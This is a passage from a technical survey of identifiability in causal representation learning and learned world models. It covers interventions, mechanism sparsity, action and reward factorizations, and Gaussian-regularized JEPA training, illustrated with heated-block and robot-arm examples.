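The method requires knowing that the two data sets share a target, but not what the target is. Without this knowledge, a model could attribute the interventions to the wrong variables. For two hidden variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that a baseline and one hard intervention per variable are enough, provided the original and replacement mechanisms don't match by coincidence. They conjecture a similar result for more variables. They tested the two-variable case on 50 simulated systems. The model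 with the correct graph and targets usually fitted new data best, and only that model recovered the variables. Their procedure fits a separate model for each combination of graph and targets, which becomes infeasible even for a moderate number of variables.

They also prove that such interventions can never determine the order or scale of the variables. Under a suitable information-theoretic measure, the strength of each causal influence is the same in all equivalent models.

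### Before-and-after pairs

A richer kind of data shows the same scene before and after an intervention. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, assume that each pair involves either a hard intervention on one unknown variable or no intervention, and that the noise behind all other variables stays the same.

Let (p, T) be the state before the intervention and (p̃, T̃) the state after it, with T = p + ε. An intervention on the temperature leaves the position unchanged, so p̃ = p. An intervention on the position also changes the temperature but leaves the noise ε unchanged, so T̃ − p̃ = T − p. The two interventions therefore produce pairs of before-and-after states that lie on different surfaces in the space of all such pairs. An invertible recoding keeps these surfaces distinct, so any two models that fit the data must group the pairs in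 the same way.

The interventions are hard, so the target's new value must also be independent of the old state. This rules out T − p as a causal variable, because after an intervention on the temperature its value is T̃ − p, which still depends on the old position. The variables can then be recovered up to order and componentwise maps, together with the causal graph, for any smooth invertible observation map.

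In experiments, training a model with an explicit causal graph could get stuck on a wrong graph. A version that represents the causal structure without an explicit graph learned the variables more reliably, including from images of a simulated robot arm operating a set of lights.

Such pairs are hard to obtain. *Causal Triplet* (2023), a benchmark for this field, points out that two observations with identical noise amount to a perfect counterfactual, which rarely occurs in nature. A robot can produce something close to one by carefully moving one object without disturbing anything else. The data sets of von Kügelgen and colleagues are easier to collect because they are separate samples, with no pairing between individual images.

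The next table compares these results and includes work by Varıcı and colleagues, as Ng and colleagues summarize it. That work uses the score, the gradient of the log density. An intervention on one variable changes only the score components for that variable and its parents. For Gaussian data with mean zero, the score is −Θx, where Θ is the precision matrix, so comparing scores generalizes comparing precision matrices.

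| Result | Data | Observation map | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Baseline and one hard intervention per variable; linear causal equations | Linear | Each variable up to order and scale; the graph |
| Ahuja and colleagues, do-interventions | Baseline and one fixed value per variable | Polynomial | Each variable up to order, shift and scale |
| Ahuja and colleagues, other interventions | Hard interventions, or soft ones after which the target's range no longer depends on its causes | Polynomial | Blocks of variables up to affine maps |
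| Varıcı and colleagues | Soft interventions on single variables | Linear | Each variable mixed with surrounding parents, and the graph, if the causal equations are nonlinear; otherwise mixed with all upstream variables |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Two different hard interventions per variable, in known pairs | Any smooth invertible map | Each variable componentwise; the graph |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Before-and-after pairs with shared noise; hard interventions on single unknown variables | Any smooth invertible map | Each variable componentwise; the graph |

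### Invariance as the common principle

In all these results, an intervention helps because of what it leaves unchanged. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) turn this observation into a general theorem and derive 30 earlier identifiability results as special cases.

The theorem mainly requires that the encoder keep all the information in the state and that part of its output share a known invariance with a group of the true variables. The invariant property depends on the data. In before-and-after pairs, it is the value of the unaffected variables; in separate interventional data sets, their distribution; and in time series, their distribution given the previous state. If the invariance is specific enough, the learner recovers the group as a block, separate from everything else. Several overlapping invariances can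 narrow the blocks down to single variables.

"Specific enough" means that the invariance breaks for any function that depends on a variable outside the group. This condition is demanding, as the earlier data sets with temperatures around 60 and around 70 degrees show. They identify the temperature T through the ratio of their densities, but the unchanged distribution of the position p does not identify p, because other functions also have the same distribution in both data sets. The two sets of temperatures are mirror images around 65, so (T − 65)² has the same distribution in both. Since position and temperature are independent here, so does p + (T − 65)². A further data set in which the spread of temperatures changes would rule out this particular function.

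Yao and colleagues conclude that finding the variables doesn't require causal assumptions. In their synthetic experiment, methods designed for interventions worked as long as the distributions had the right invariance, even when the change between data sets was not a valid causal intervention. This agrees with the remark above about picking out frames at 60 degrees. Finding the causal graph, however, often requires genuine interventions or assumptions about the graph. The variables may be enough for a monitor that only reads the current temperature, but predicting how a new control action will change the temperature also requires causal knowledge.

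### When changes affect several variables at once

Most of these theorems assume clean interventions on single variables, which are rare. A push also warms the block, and a drug seldom affects only one process in a cell. Squires and colleagues acknowledge that some molecules won't be selective enough and suggest filtering them out. A difference in precision matrices of rank three or more would show that an intervention acted directly on several variables, but a lower rank doesn't prove that it acted on only one.

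More varied data can replace clean interventions. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) covers linear observation maps. Ng and colleagues allow any smooth invertible map. Their environments may differ by soft or hard changes to any number of variables, and the targets may be unknown. However, they assume that each variable is a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise, whose size may depend on the parents, and that the mechanisms vary enough between environments.

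The first kind of noise shows how they find the direction of the arrows. For T = f(p) + ε, where the noise has variance σ² and p is Gaussian with variance v, the log density of the state is

−p²/(2v) − (T − f(p))²/(2σ²) + constant.

The second derivative of the log density with respect to T is −1/σ², which is constant. The second derivative with respect to p is −1/v + [(T − f(p))f″(p) − f′(p)²]/σ², which varies with the state if f is curved. The learner can therefore find a variable without children by checking that its third derivatives are zero. That variable's neighbours in the network of conditional dependences are its parents. The learner then fixes this part of the graph and repeats the search among the remaining variables. If f is linear, both second derivatives are constant and can't be used to tell which variable has no children, so the theorem does not cover systems that are linear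 in all environments.

This recovers the complete causal graph, and each learned variable is a function of the true one and possibly its surrounding parents. In the chain s₁ → s₂ → s₃, the first two learned variables each depend only on their true counterparts, while the third may depend on both s₃ and s₂. Ng and colleagues saw this pattern in simulations with three variables.

The number of environments required grows with the number of variables and connections. The paper's formula gives a minimum of 8 for two connected variables, 14 for a chain of three and 56 for a chain of ten. These environments must also differ in sufficiently many independent ways. The paper's evidence comes from simulations, and applications to real data are left for future work.

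### When an agent's actions count as interventions

A record of a robot's actions and their consequences supports causal conclusions only under certain conditions, even though a robot that chooses its own actions seems to be an ideal source of interventions. Kori and Russo list three conditions that allow a learned transition model P(next state | state, action) to predict what happens when someone sets the action from outside.

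**The action must be chosen at random, or at least have no unrecorded cause that also affects the outcome.** Suppose the fan fails half the time, and a failure warms the block by 10 degrees in the next step. High heat adds another 5 degrees. An operator who hears the fan stop chooses low heat in 90% of those cases, and chooses high heat in 90% of the others. In the records, low heat precedes an average rise of 0.9 × 10 = 9 degrees, and high heat precedes an average rise of 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6 degrees. A model can predict these records perfectly and still wrongly imply that turning up the heat slows the warming. Random heater settings would give averages of 5 and 10 degrees, revealing the true effect of 5 degrees. A learned state that includes the fan's condition would also reveal it.

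**Coverage.** Every action of interest must have a positive probability in every relevant state, which the thermostat from the first section rules out.

The third condition, consistency, requires that a recorded action be the same as the one someone later wants to take. If an operator's "half power" also involved opening a vent, the model's prediction for half power alone would be wrong.

Meeting these conditions determines the effect of an action on a given state representation. Whether the actions also help to identify that representation depends on which mechanisms they change. In Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026), *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, each data set has an action label that names the variables it targets. Wu and colleagues also assume that actions influence the observations only through the hidden state. A pushing arm visible in the image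 would violate this assumption unless its position counted as part of the state. They take the causal graph as known and the observation map as linear, and focus on estimation from noisy, finite data.

We usually know which command a robot gave, but not which hidden variable the command affects. For interventions on single variables, Ng and colleagues show that knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to a renaming of the variables. If a control acts on only one variable, using it at two settings gives two interventions that we know share a target.

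Most control actions are soft, however. In the rule T′ = 0.8T + a, the heater setting a changes the next temperature but leaves it dependent on the current one, so results for hard interventions don't apply directly. Yao and colleagues add that interventions in a time series fit neither of the usual categories. They aren't ordinary interventions, which act on a fresh sample, or before-and-after counterfactuals, since the other variables keep changing under their own dynamics. If each action directly affects only a few variables, that sparsity provides further information.

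## Sparse dependencies and recovery of groups of variables

A command to a machine usually acts directly on only a few of its variables. If a learned model uses the wrong coordinates, the same command typically has to act on more of them, so the model's causal graph needs more arrows than the true one. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021) therefore choose the model with the fewest arrows among those that predict equally well. They call this principle mechanism sparsity.

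### Counting arrows before and after a rotation

Give the block a third state variable, the speed v of a cooling fan, and three controls. With all variables measured as deviations from normal operation, in suitable units, let

p′ = p + a₁ + a₂² + noise

T′ = T + a₁² + a₃ + noise

v′ = v + a₂ − a₃² + noise.

A push a₁ moves the block, and friction warms it whichever way it moves. The fan control a₂ changes the fan's speed, and the draught shifts the block. The heater a₃ warms the block and draws power from the fan. The noise terms are independent Gaussians with the same constant variance. As in the earlier results for constant Gaussian noise, prediction determines the state only up to an affine map, which may be a rotation.

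Rotating position and temperature by 45 degrees gives u₁ = (p + T)/√2 and u₂ = (T − p)/√2, with u₃ = v.

| Control | True variables it affects | Arrows | Rotated coordinates it affects | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | p, T | 2 | u₁, u₂ | 2 |
| Fan control | p, v | 2 | u₁, u₂, u₃ | 3 |
| Heater | T, v | 2 | u₁, u₂, u₃ | 3 |
| Total | | 6 | | 8 |

No other affine recoding uses fewer than six arrows. A push of size a₁ changes the state by (a₁, a₁², 0), so pushes of different sizes move it in different directions in the plane of p and T. At most one learned coordinate can be unaffected by all of these pushes, and it must be v up to scale and shift. Likewise, only T is unaffected by the fan control, and only p is unaffected by the heater. Each control therefore needs at least two arrows, and a model with six in total must use p, T and v as its coordinates.

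Without the squares, counting arrows could not settle which model is right. Suppose each control shifted its two variables by equal amounts, in proportion to its setting. In the coordinates (p + T)/√2, (p − T + 2v)/√6 and (p − T − v)/√3, a push would affect one coordinate, the fan control two and the heater three, which also makes six arrows. Lachapelle and colleagues exclude such ties with a "sufficient influence" condition, which requires the effect of each action to vary in as many independent ways as the action has targets. In a linear model with constant Gaussian noise, an action meets this condition only if it has a single target.

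### Which variables the arrows separate

The general theorem allows curved recodings and noise of any smooth distribution. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of log p(s′ | s, a), each taken with respect to one next-state variable and one action. An entry is zero wherever the graph has no arrow, because the next-state variables are independent given the past. If J is the derivative matrix of the map from learned to true states, the corresponding matrix of the learned model is

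Ĥ = JᵀH.

Mixing variables adds non-zero entries to J, which tend to make zero entries of Ĥ non-zero. Under the influence condition, the learned graph must contain a renamed copy of the true graph. If the learned graph has no more arrows than the true one, the two are therefore the same up to renaming. Continuity keeps the renaming the same everywhere, as in Schur's result on hidden actions.

Each action then identifies the group of variables it affects, and overlaps between groups can identify smaller groups. In the example, p is the only variable that both the push and the fan control affect. The same reasoning applies to arrows between past and future state variables, which have their own influence condition. If the learner minimizes the number of both kinds of arrows, the learned counterpart of one variable can depend on a second variable only if every action and past variable that affects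 the first also affects the second, and the second affects every future variable that the first affects.

The graphical criterion for full recovery is that no variable may share all the arrows of another. The 2021 theorem assumed this criterion and exponential-family distributions. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) dropped the criterion and described which variables remain mixed without it. The later nonparametric version also dropped the exponential-family assumption.

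The criterion holds whenever each variable depends on its own past and no two variables directly affect each other, but it can fail when there is feedback. In the scene with the tree, the robot and the ball, all three positions are recoverable if the robot pushes the ball but the ball doesn't affect the robot. If the robot also follows the ball, their two positions stay mixed, while the tree's position remains separate.

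Machines with safety controls contain many feedback loops. If a fan speeds up when a block is hot and then cools it, the block's temperature T and the fan speed v have the same arrows in the dependency graph. Adding a heater control that acts only on T gives T an arrow that v lacks. The learned variable for T then depends only on T, although the learned variable for v may still depend on T as well as v. This partial recovery is enough for checking a limit on temperature.

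### Parameters of a dynamical system

*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extends the principle to hidden parameters such as masses and damping coefficients. The learner observes the state x directly. The parameters θ stay fixed during a run but differ between runs, and the state follows x′ = f(x, θ) without noise. Arrows in the dependency graph lead from parameters to components of the state.

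Under their theorem, a model with no more arrows than the true system recovers every parameter, up to reordering and a separate map applied to each one, provided no parameter affects every state component that another parameter affects. Each run must also determine its parameters uniquely, and the parameters' effects must vary enough. Finally, trajectories must connect the different regions of the state space, or the guarantee holds only within each region separately.

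A single graph for the whole system can hide useful structure, because it includes every arrow that is ever active. One of the paper's test systems is a particle with separate horizontal and vertical damping and a spring that goes slack near the origin. Over a full run, the spring affects everything that the horizontal damping affects, so the criterion fails. While the spring is slack, only the damping acts, and the learner can isolate it. Baumgartner and colleagues use this idea to prove a local criterion, under which a parameter remains mixed only if some other parameter affects all of the same components in every region.

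The algorithm has an encoder that compresses a recorded trajectory into a few parameters and a decoder that predicts the trajectory from those parameters and the starting state. The decoder, a transformer named SPARTAN, selects at each state which parameters can pass information to which objects. Training minimizes the number of these paths while keeping the other losses, mainly the prediction error, below a set level, so it doesn't require knowing the true number of dependencies.

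Baumgartner and colleagues compared four decoders on four simulated systems, with eight random seeds each. All four predicted about equally well. On the two systems that meet the global criterion, SPARTAN and a model with one fixed sparse graph reached correlations close to 1 between learned and true parameters, while the decoders without a sparsity penalty did worse. On the other two systems, only SPARTAN recovered the parameters consistently. An ordinary transformer also did well on one of these, a set of five colliding balls, perhaps because attention already tends toward sparse connections. The theorem requires knowing the number of parameters in advance, and the researchers did not test whether recovering the parameters helps with later tasks.

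### When real effects are dense

Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity cannot separate any variables if the true graph is fully connected. This is a concern because in real systems nearly every variable may affect every other.

Dense dynamics can also make the sparsest model wrong. Suppose two touching blocks exchange heat:

T₁′ = 0.9T₁ + 0.1T₂ and T₂′ = 0.1T₁ + 0.9T₂,

each with independent Gaussian noise of the same size. This takes four arrows. But the sum of the temperatures keeps its value and their difference shrinks by a fifth each step, apart from noise, so a model with these two coordinates needs only two arrows and predicts just as well. A heater under the first block brings the totals to five for the true model and four for the false one. Someone who trusted the sparsest model would then look in vain for a coordinate that shows whether T₁ is below its limit. The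 example is a small case of a construction by Lachapelle and colleagues, and it violates the influence condition for arrows between state variables because the dynamics are linear. Counting only the heater's arrows would give the right answer, one against two.

The method can still work when effects are dense. In the first example, each control affects two of the three variables, and recovery succeeds because the controls affect different pairs. Effects that are dense over a whole run can also be sparse at each moment, as with the colliding balls. Many weak effects are harder to handle, because in these theorems an arrow counts however weak it is, and the theorems do not bound the error from leaving weak arrows out.

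### Four groups defined by actions and rewards

Often it is enough to separate groups of variables. *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFactor, a method that sorts state variables by whether the last action affects them directly and whether they influence the present or a future reward, either directly or through other variables.

| Direct effect of the last action | Influence on reward | Example for a car |
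|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Its speed, position and direction |
| No | Yes | Surrounding vehicles, weather |
| Yes | No | Music |
| No | No | Remote scenery |

The theorem guarantees block recovery of each group. It assumes that the groups are independent given the previous state, with no effects within a single time step. The observation and the total future reward must together determine the state and any other influences on the reward. The derivatives of this relation must also vary enough, which excludes linear relations.

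The proof has four steps.

1. Actions change the distribution of the variables they affect and leave the others alone. This separates the first and third groups, taken together, from the rest.
2. In the learned model, the reward depends only on the coordinates labelled reward-relevant. If a true reward-relevant variable depended on any other learned coordinate, the reward would too. This identifies the first and second groups together.
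3. The first group is the overlap of these two sets. Its learned coordinates are functions of each set alone, so they can depend only on the variables common to both.
4. Removing the first group from each set leaves the second and third, and the fourth is what remains.

The stated conditions do not specify how strongly actions must change the distributions in the first step, though the argument appears to need enough variation, as in nonlinear ICA.

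On synthetic data, Liu and colleagues could predict the true groups from the learned ones, and vice versa, with an average R² of about 0.98. In a simulated robot task with visual distractions, a policy given only the two reward-relevant groups did better than policies given other combinations.

The groups do not always match their everyday descriptions. In a cart-and-pole task, the pole's angle ended up among the variables that actions do not affect, because a force on the cart reaches the pole one step later. In the robot task, the goal was to turn a screen green by pressing a button, yet the screen's greenness ended up in a reward-irrelevant group, because the color adds no information about the reward beyond whether the arm is pressing the button.

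### Control that takes several steps

Testing for control one step at a time can fail, as it does for the pole's angle. *Identifiable Representation and Model Learning for Latent Dynamic Systems* (Zhang and Xie, 2024) gives a simpler example. A force changes an object's velocity in the next step and its position only in the step after that. Given the current position and velocity, the next position is independent of the force, so a one-step test wrongly classifies position as uncontrollable.

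They use a standard form from control theory that arranges the state as a chain of successive values. For the object with mass m, position p and force F,

p(t+2) = 2p(t+1) − p(t) + F(t)/m.

The state is (p(t), p(t+1)), and the force enters only at the end of the chain. The learner trains an encoder and a dynamics model of this form to predict the next state. For a linear system with one input, Zhang and Xie prove that the learned state is a constant multiple of the true one and that the learner recovers the chain's coefficients exactly. If these coefficients add up to 1, as they do here, the learned state may also differ from the true one by an unknown offset. Two position readings fix both the scale and the offset.

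In the proof, perfect prediction for every input implies that the map from true to learned states has the same slope at any two states that differ only by the effect of an input. Over n steps, the inputs can shift an n-dimensional state in every direction, so the slope is the same everywhere and the map is affine. The chain form then leaves only a change of scale and the possible offset.

The result does not require noise, unlike most theorems for time series above. It extends to systems that are nonlinear in the state but linear in the input, and to several inputs if each one enters its own chain. However, the experimenter must know the length of the chain and be able to set the inputs freely, and one observation must determine the whole state. In simulations of noise-free linear systems, the correlation between learned and true states was at least 0.996. On one of these systems, a model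 in which inputs act directly on every variable reached a correlation of only 0.283. The physical quantities of interest may be combinations of the chain's coordinates rather than the coordinates themselves.

### Variables that matter for a task

Zheng, Feng and colleagues use task variables instead of rewards to mark a group of state variables as important in *Provably Learning Task-Relevant World Representation* (2025). They give the full theory in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026). A task variable might record whether a robot has grasped an object. It depends on some state variables, such as the positions of the gripper and the object, and not on others, such as the lighting.

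The first part of the theory identifies which tasks are active at each point in a recording. It divides the recording into segments of at least two steps and treats each task as a common effect of the actions that serve it. Two segments share a task exactly when their final states are dependent, given the task and the states immediately before and after each of them. The test works even if tasks interleave or the recording has breaks.

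The second part concerns a single time step. A model that fits the data without a sparsity penalty uses at least as many latent variables for each task as the true system, but it may mix relevant variables with irrelevant ones. If the model also has no more dependencies between tasks and latent variables than the true system, the variables it uses for a task are an invertible function of the true task-relevant ones alone. As with actions, mixing in an irrelevant variable would add a dependency. The result requires the task to respond to its variables in enough different ways, which excludes a task variable that is a linear function of several state variables.

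Zheng and colleagues' result requires no interventions, parametric assumptions or links between time steps. The learner receives the task variables as well as the images, so the result is consistent with the impossibility theorem for independent images. They suggest inferring the task variables if they weren't recorded, but the result then depends on that inference. In simulations where a fifth of the latent variables were relevant, the learned group captured most of the information in the true group and little about the other latent variables. The paper gives no finite-sample guarantee.

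### Using a recovered group

Block recovery is enough to keep or discard a whole group. A car's planner can discard the scenery without losing information about other vehicles, and changes in the scenery will not affect its input. But a group irrelevant to the reward may still matter for safety. If the reward for moving the block does not depend on its temperature, directly or indirectly, IFactor places temperature in a reward-irrelevant group, and a planner that discards this group cannot detect that the block is overheating. To keep temperature, the designer has to include overheating in the reward or make temperature a task variable.

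Block recovery is not enough to check a limit on one variable inside a group. Suppose a car's speed V and position p belong to one group, and the learned coordinates are u₁ = V + 0.01p² and u₂ = p. A speed limit of 20 then becomes u₁ − 0.01u₂² < 20, and block recovery does not determine this formula.

Speedometer readings can help to find the boundary, and block recovery reduces the number needed. The boundary depends only on the group's two coordinates, so a grid with ten levels of each takes 100 readings. If all six variables of a larger state were mixed, a grid with ten levels of each would take a million. In both cases, estimating the boundary between grid points requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how sharply it can curve.

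## World models trained to predict their own representations

Many recent world models don't reconstruct images. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts only the learned latent state of the next observation, so it uses no capacity to reproduce every pixel. But without a decoder, training includes no check that the latent state still describes the scene. Huang pointed out that such a model can also encode its latent state differently, adjust its predictor to match, and predict just as well. Two theoretical papers from 2026 show that, for certain systems, requiring the learned state to follow a Gaussian distribution removes nearly all of this freedom in the encoding.

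### Preventing collapse

An encoder can most easily make the next latent state predictable by mapping every image to the same point. The prediction error is then zero, but the representation is useless, which is called collapse. LeJEPA (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) prevents collapse with a second training term, SIGReg, which penalizes the encoder if its outputs over the whole data set deviate from a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction). Because this is hard to test directly in many dimensions, SIGReg projects the learned states onto random directions and tests whether each one-dimensional projection looks Gaussian.

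According to *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026), LeWorldModel was the first JEPA world model to train stably from raw pixels with SIGReg as its only protection against collapse. It takes actions as inputs, and a planner can use it to search for good action sequences.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero analyze the simpler LeJEPA objective, which has no actions and no predictor. The encoder receives pairs of successive images, and training minimizes the average squared distance between their learned states u and u′ while keeping u Gaussian. Each standardized coordinate of the true state follows

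s′ᵢ = ρsᵢ + √(1 − ρ²) ηᵢ,

where the ηᵢ are independent standard Gaussian noise terms. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a coordinate's successive values and is the same for all coordinates. If ρ = 0.9, a block that is 2 standard deviations warmer than average will be 1.8 warmer at the next step, on average. The noise keeps the variance at 1.

### Why training favors straight coordinates

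Each learned coordinate has variance 1, so the expected squared distance between its successive values is 2 minus twice their correlation. Training therefore favors coordinates whose successive values are highly correlated.

Let T be the standardized temperature. Its correlation with the next value is ρ. For the squared temperature,

E[T′² − 1 given T] = ρ²T² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(T² − 1),

so the feature T² − 1 has a correlation of only ρ². A similar calculation for T³ − 3T gives ρ³. These expressions are Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when T is a standard Gaussian variable. Any function of T with finite variance is a sum of them. With several variables, the polynomials are products and their degrees add up, so the product pT of position and temperature has degree 2 and a correlation of ρ × ρ.

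Polynomials of different degrees also stay uncorrelated across time steps. The correlation of any feature is therefore the weighted average

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …,

where w_d is the share of the feature's variance that comes from degree d.

| Feature, scaled to variance 1 | Degree | Correlation if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0.9 |
| (T² − 1)/√2 | 2 | 0.81 |
| pT | 2 | 0.81 |
| (T³ − 3T)/√6 | 3 | 0.729 |
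| √0.8·T + √0.2·(T² − 1)/√2 | 80% degree 1, 20% degree 2 | 0.882 |

No feature can have a correlation above ρ, and only linear features reach ρ. For N coordinates, the training loss is therefore at least 2(1 − ρ)N, with equality only if every learned coordinate is a linear function of the true state. The learned coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so u = Qs, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The learned state then also follows the true dynamics, with the same ρ.

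The theorem doesn't assume that the encoder is smooth. It also doesn't need to assume that the encoder keeps all the information, because an encoder that dropped part of the state could not reach the minimum. The theorem rules out the distance-dependent rotation described earlier because that map is curved, which lowers the correlation of its coordinates over time. The researchers checked this proof and their other main ones in the proof assistant Lean, taking some standard mathematical results as axioms.

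### When training stops short of the optimum

Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds the minimum for linear coordinates, and let ε measure how far the covariance matrix of u is from the identity. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero prove that some rotation or reflection Q satisfies

E‖u − Qs‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)).

D bounds the variance in the nonlinear parts of the learned state, and the second term bounds how far the linear part is from a rotation.

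Suppose both learned coordinates of the block are 80–20 mixtures like the one in the table, one built from position and the other from temperature. The loss is then 2 × (2 − 2 × 0.882) = 0.472, and its minimum is 0.4. So δ = 0.072 and D = 0.072/0.18 = 0.4, which equals the combined variance of the two quadratic parts. With ε = 0, the bound on the mean squared error is 0.56, and the actual error is about 0.42.

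This error is an average over all states, and it can be much larger in rare ones. For a block 3 standard deviations warmer than average, the mixture gives a learned coordinate of about 5.2 instead of 3. For a block 3 standard deviations colder, it gives −0.15 instead of −3, which is close to the value for an average block. If hot blocks are rare in the data, a small average error is therefore weak evidence that the learned coordinate is accurate for overheating blocks.

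### The conditions on the true state

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero prove that linear recovery requires a Gaussian state in systems whose coordinates are independent, keep the same distribution over time and receive noise that doesn't depend on the state. If every optimal encoder with uncorrelated, unit-variance outputs is linear in such a system, the true state must be Gaussian.

The argument treats the system in continuous time. For a coordinate with density p, the most predictable function φ satisfies

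φ″ + (log p)′φ′ = −cφ

for some positive constant c. If φ is linear, φ″ is zero and φ′ is constant, so (log p)′ must be linear too. Then log p is quadratic, which makes p Gaussian. For other distributions, the most predictable function still always rises or always falls, but it is curved. In classical linear ICA the roles are reversed, because Gaussian variables are the ones it cannot separate.

The Hermite calculation requires a linear transition as well as a Gaussian state. For example, the true coordinate could change sign at each step whenever it lies within one standard deviation of its mean, before the usual shrinking and noise are applied. Its distribution would stay Gaussian, but the transition would be nonlinear, so the calculation would no longer apply.

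The coordinates must also change at similar speeds. Suppose the correlation between successive values is 0.95 for position and 0.85 for temperature. The correlation for squared position is 0.95² ≈ 0.90, higher than for temperature. If training requires only uncorrelated outputs with variance 1, the best two-dimensional learned state consists of the position and its square and contains no information about temperature. The researchers observed this kind of substitution in trained encoders. Uncorrelated coordinates of a joint Gaussian are independent, and a variable is not independent of its square. An exactly Gaussian learned state would therefore exclude this particular pair, but training meets the Gaussian requirement only approximately.

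### Experiments with known states

In simulations that satisfied all the assumptions, the model recovered the true state almost perfectly. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, tested up to 1,024 latent dimensions. At that size, a linear function of the learned state explained more than 99.9% of the variance of the true state (R² above 0.999), compared with about 76% for a linear function of the raw observations. The current version extends the result to 2,048 dimensions. At 4,096 dimensions, R² fell to 0.66 with a batch size of 256 but was 0.9994 with a batch size of 1,024. The encoder had the right architecture to invert the observation map, so these tests show that the training objective works at scale but are weaker evidence about whether an ordinary image encoder would succeed.

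Recovering the true state also depended on the weight of the Gaussian term. In two-dimensional tests, the representation contained almost no information about the state when the term had half the total weight, and a negligible weight was too small for recovery.

A harder test used images of Reacher, a simulated arm whose true state is its two joint angles. When the angles followed the Gaussian random walk that the theorem assumes, R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and above. One possible reason is that the loss from a quadratic feature is 1 + ρ times the loss from a linear one, so the relative penalty for curvature grows with ρ.

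The second data set came from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy controlled the arm. The researchers paired frames 1 to 64 steps apart. The table shows R² for linear fits in both directions. R² can be negative here because they measured it on new images.

| Steps between paired frames | Learned state from true angles | Shoulder angle from learned state | Wrist angle from learned state |
|---|---|---|---|
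| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

With successive frames, a linear readout could not recover the wrist angle at all. Even at the best spacing, the true angles explained only half the variance of the learned state, although both angles could be read from it fairly well. The arm and the rendering were the same as before, so the difference came from how the data were collected. The policy kept the wrist mostly in two positions, the joints changed at different speeds, and the shoulder sometimes turned past the point where its angle wraps around. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these three factors. All the test images came from the Gaussian distribution, so unfamiliar arm positions may also explain part of the gap.

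Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero recommend collecting training data with exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions. For a heated block, this would mean sometimes turning up the heater when the block is already hot, which may be unacceptable near the safety limit.

The theorem assumes that the learned state has as many coordinates as the true one. When the true state had eight dimensions, an encoder with fewer recovered some directions well and the rest poorly. An engineer who chose too small a latent state could therefore lose the temperature altogether. When the encoder had too many dimensions, the extra ones either shrank to almost nothing or encoded nonlinear functions of the state, depending on the observation map. In both cases, the covariance of the learned state moved away from the identity once the encoder had more dimensions than the true state, so a user could estimate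 the right number without labels.

Adding a learned predictor, as LeWorldModel does, left recovery of the true states almost unchanged at about 0.99 in an eight-dimensional test. For flexible predictors this result is only empirical, since they could in principle compensate for a curved latent state. These are the researchers' own tests in simulations with known states, not independent tests of trained world models.

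### Planning with a rotated state

If u = Qs, any sequence of actions produces learned states that are rotated copies of the true ones. The planning theorem concerns costs that rotations leave unchanged, so every plan has the same expected cost in both sets of coordinates, and the same plan is best in both. The theorem assumes that the planner has the correct dynamics for the learned state.

Under a strict reading of the theorem's condition, the cost must stay the same under every rotation, so it can depend on the state only through its distance from the average state. As in the earlier planning example, distance to some other goal also works if the planner encodes an image of that goal. A general quadratic cost sᵀWs has to be rewritten as uᵀ(QWQᵀ)u, which requires knowing Q. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) calls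 the theorem's condition on costs strong.

Safety limits usually violate it. For example, Reacher's wrist cannot turn beyond 2.79 radians in either direction, and a limit on one joint singles out one axis of the state space. As with the 80-degree limit in the first section, planning then requires knowing which direction in the learned space the limit applies to.

The researchers tested planning on Reacher by drawing a straight line between the learned states of a start image and a goal image, then finding the stored image closest to each point on the line. The encoder trained on random-walk data gave paths about as short as straight lines in the true joint angles. The policy-trained encoder gave longer, curved paths. The test evaluated the geometry of the learned space, since no planner had to choose actions.

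### Removing the rotation

No test of the latent distribution can reveal the rotation, because a standard Gaussian has the same distribution after any rotation. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a household robot that should slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one learned coordinate mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, changing that coordinate affects both positions.

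Their solution uses the same kind of sparsity as in the previous section, but in how the observations depend on the latent variables. Suppose one sensor responds to position and temperature and another only to temperature, which makes three dependencies. After a 45-degree rotation, each learned coordinate affects both sensors, which makes four. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues prove that if the state is known up to rotation, choosing the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers every variable up to order and sign. The proof requires that no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities, and that the sensors respond nonlinearly enough that dependencies cannot cancel. The second condition excludes a linear sensor that responds to several variables.

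The block seen through a thermal camera fails the first condition if nothing else in the image depends on the block's state. Every pixel that the bright patch can cover depends on both position and temperature, so both variables affect the same pixels. If the image also showed a warning lamp that responds only to temperature, the two variables would no longer affect exactly the same pixels.

The method estimates how the observations change with the learned state around many sample points, then searches for the rotation that makes these effects sparsest. It works on an encoder that has already been trained and needs no labels. In tests with encoders trained on the pixels of rendered images, it separated the variables about as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. When two variables affected exactly the same observations, it recovered the pair but didn't separate them. The method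 hasn't yet been tried on a physical robot, and its guarantee holds only if the earlier training recovered the state up to rotation.

### Adding actions

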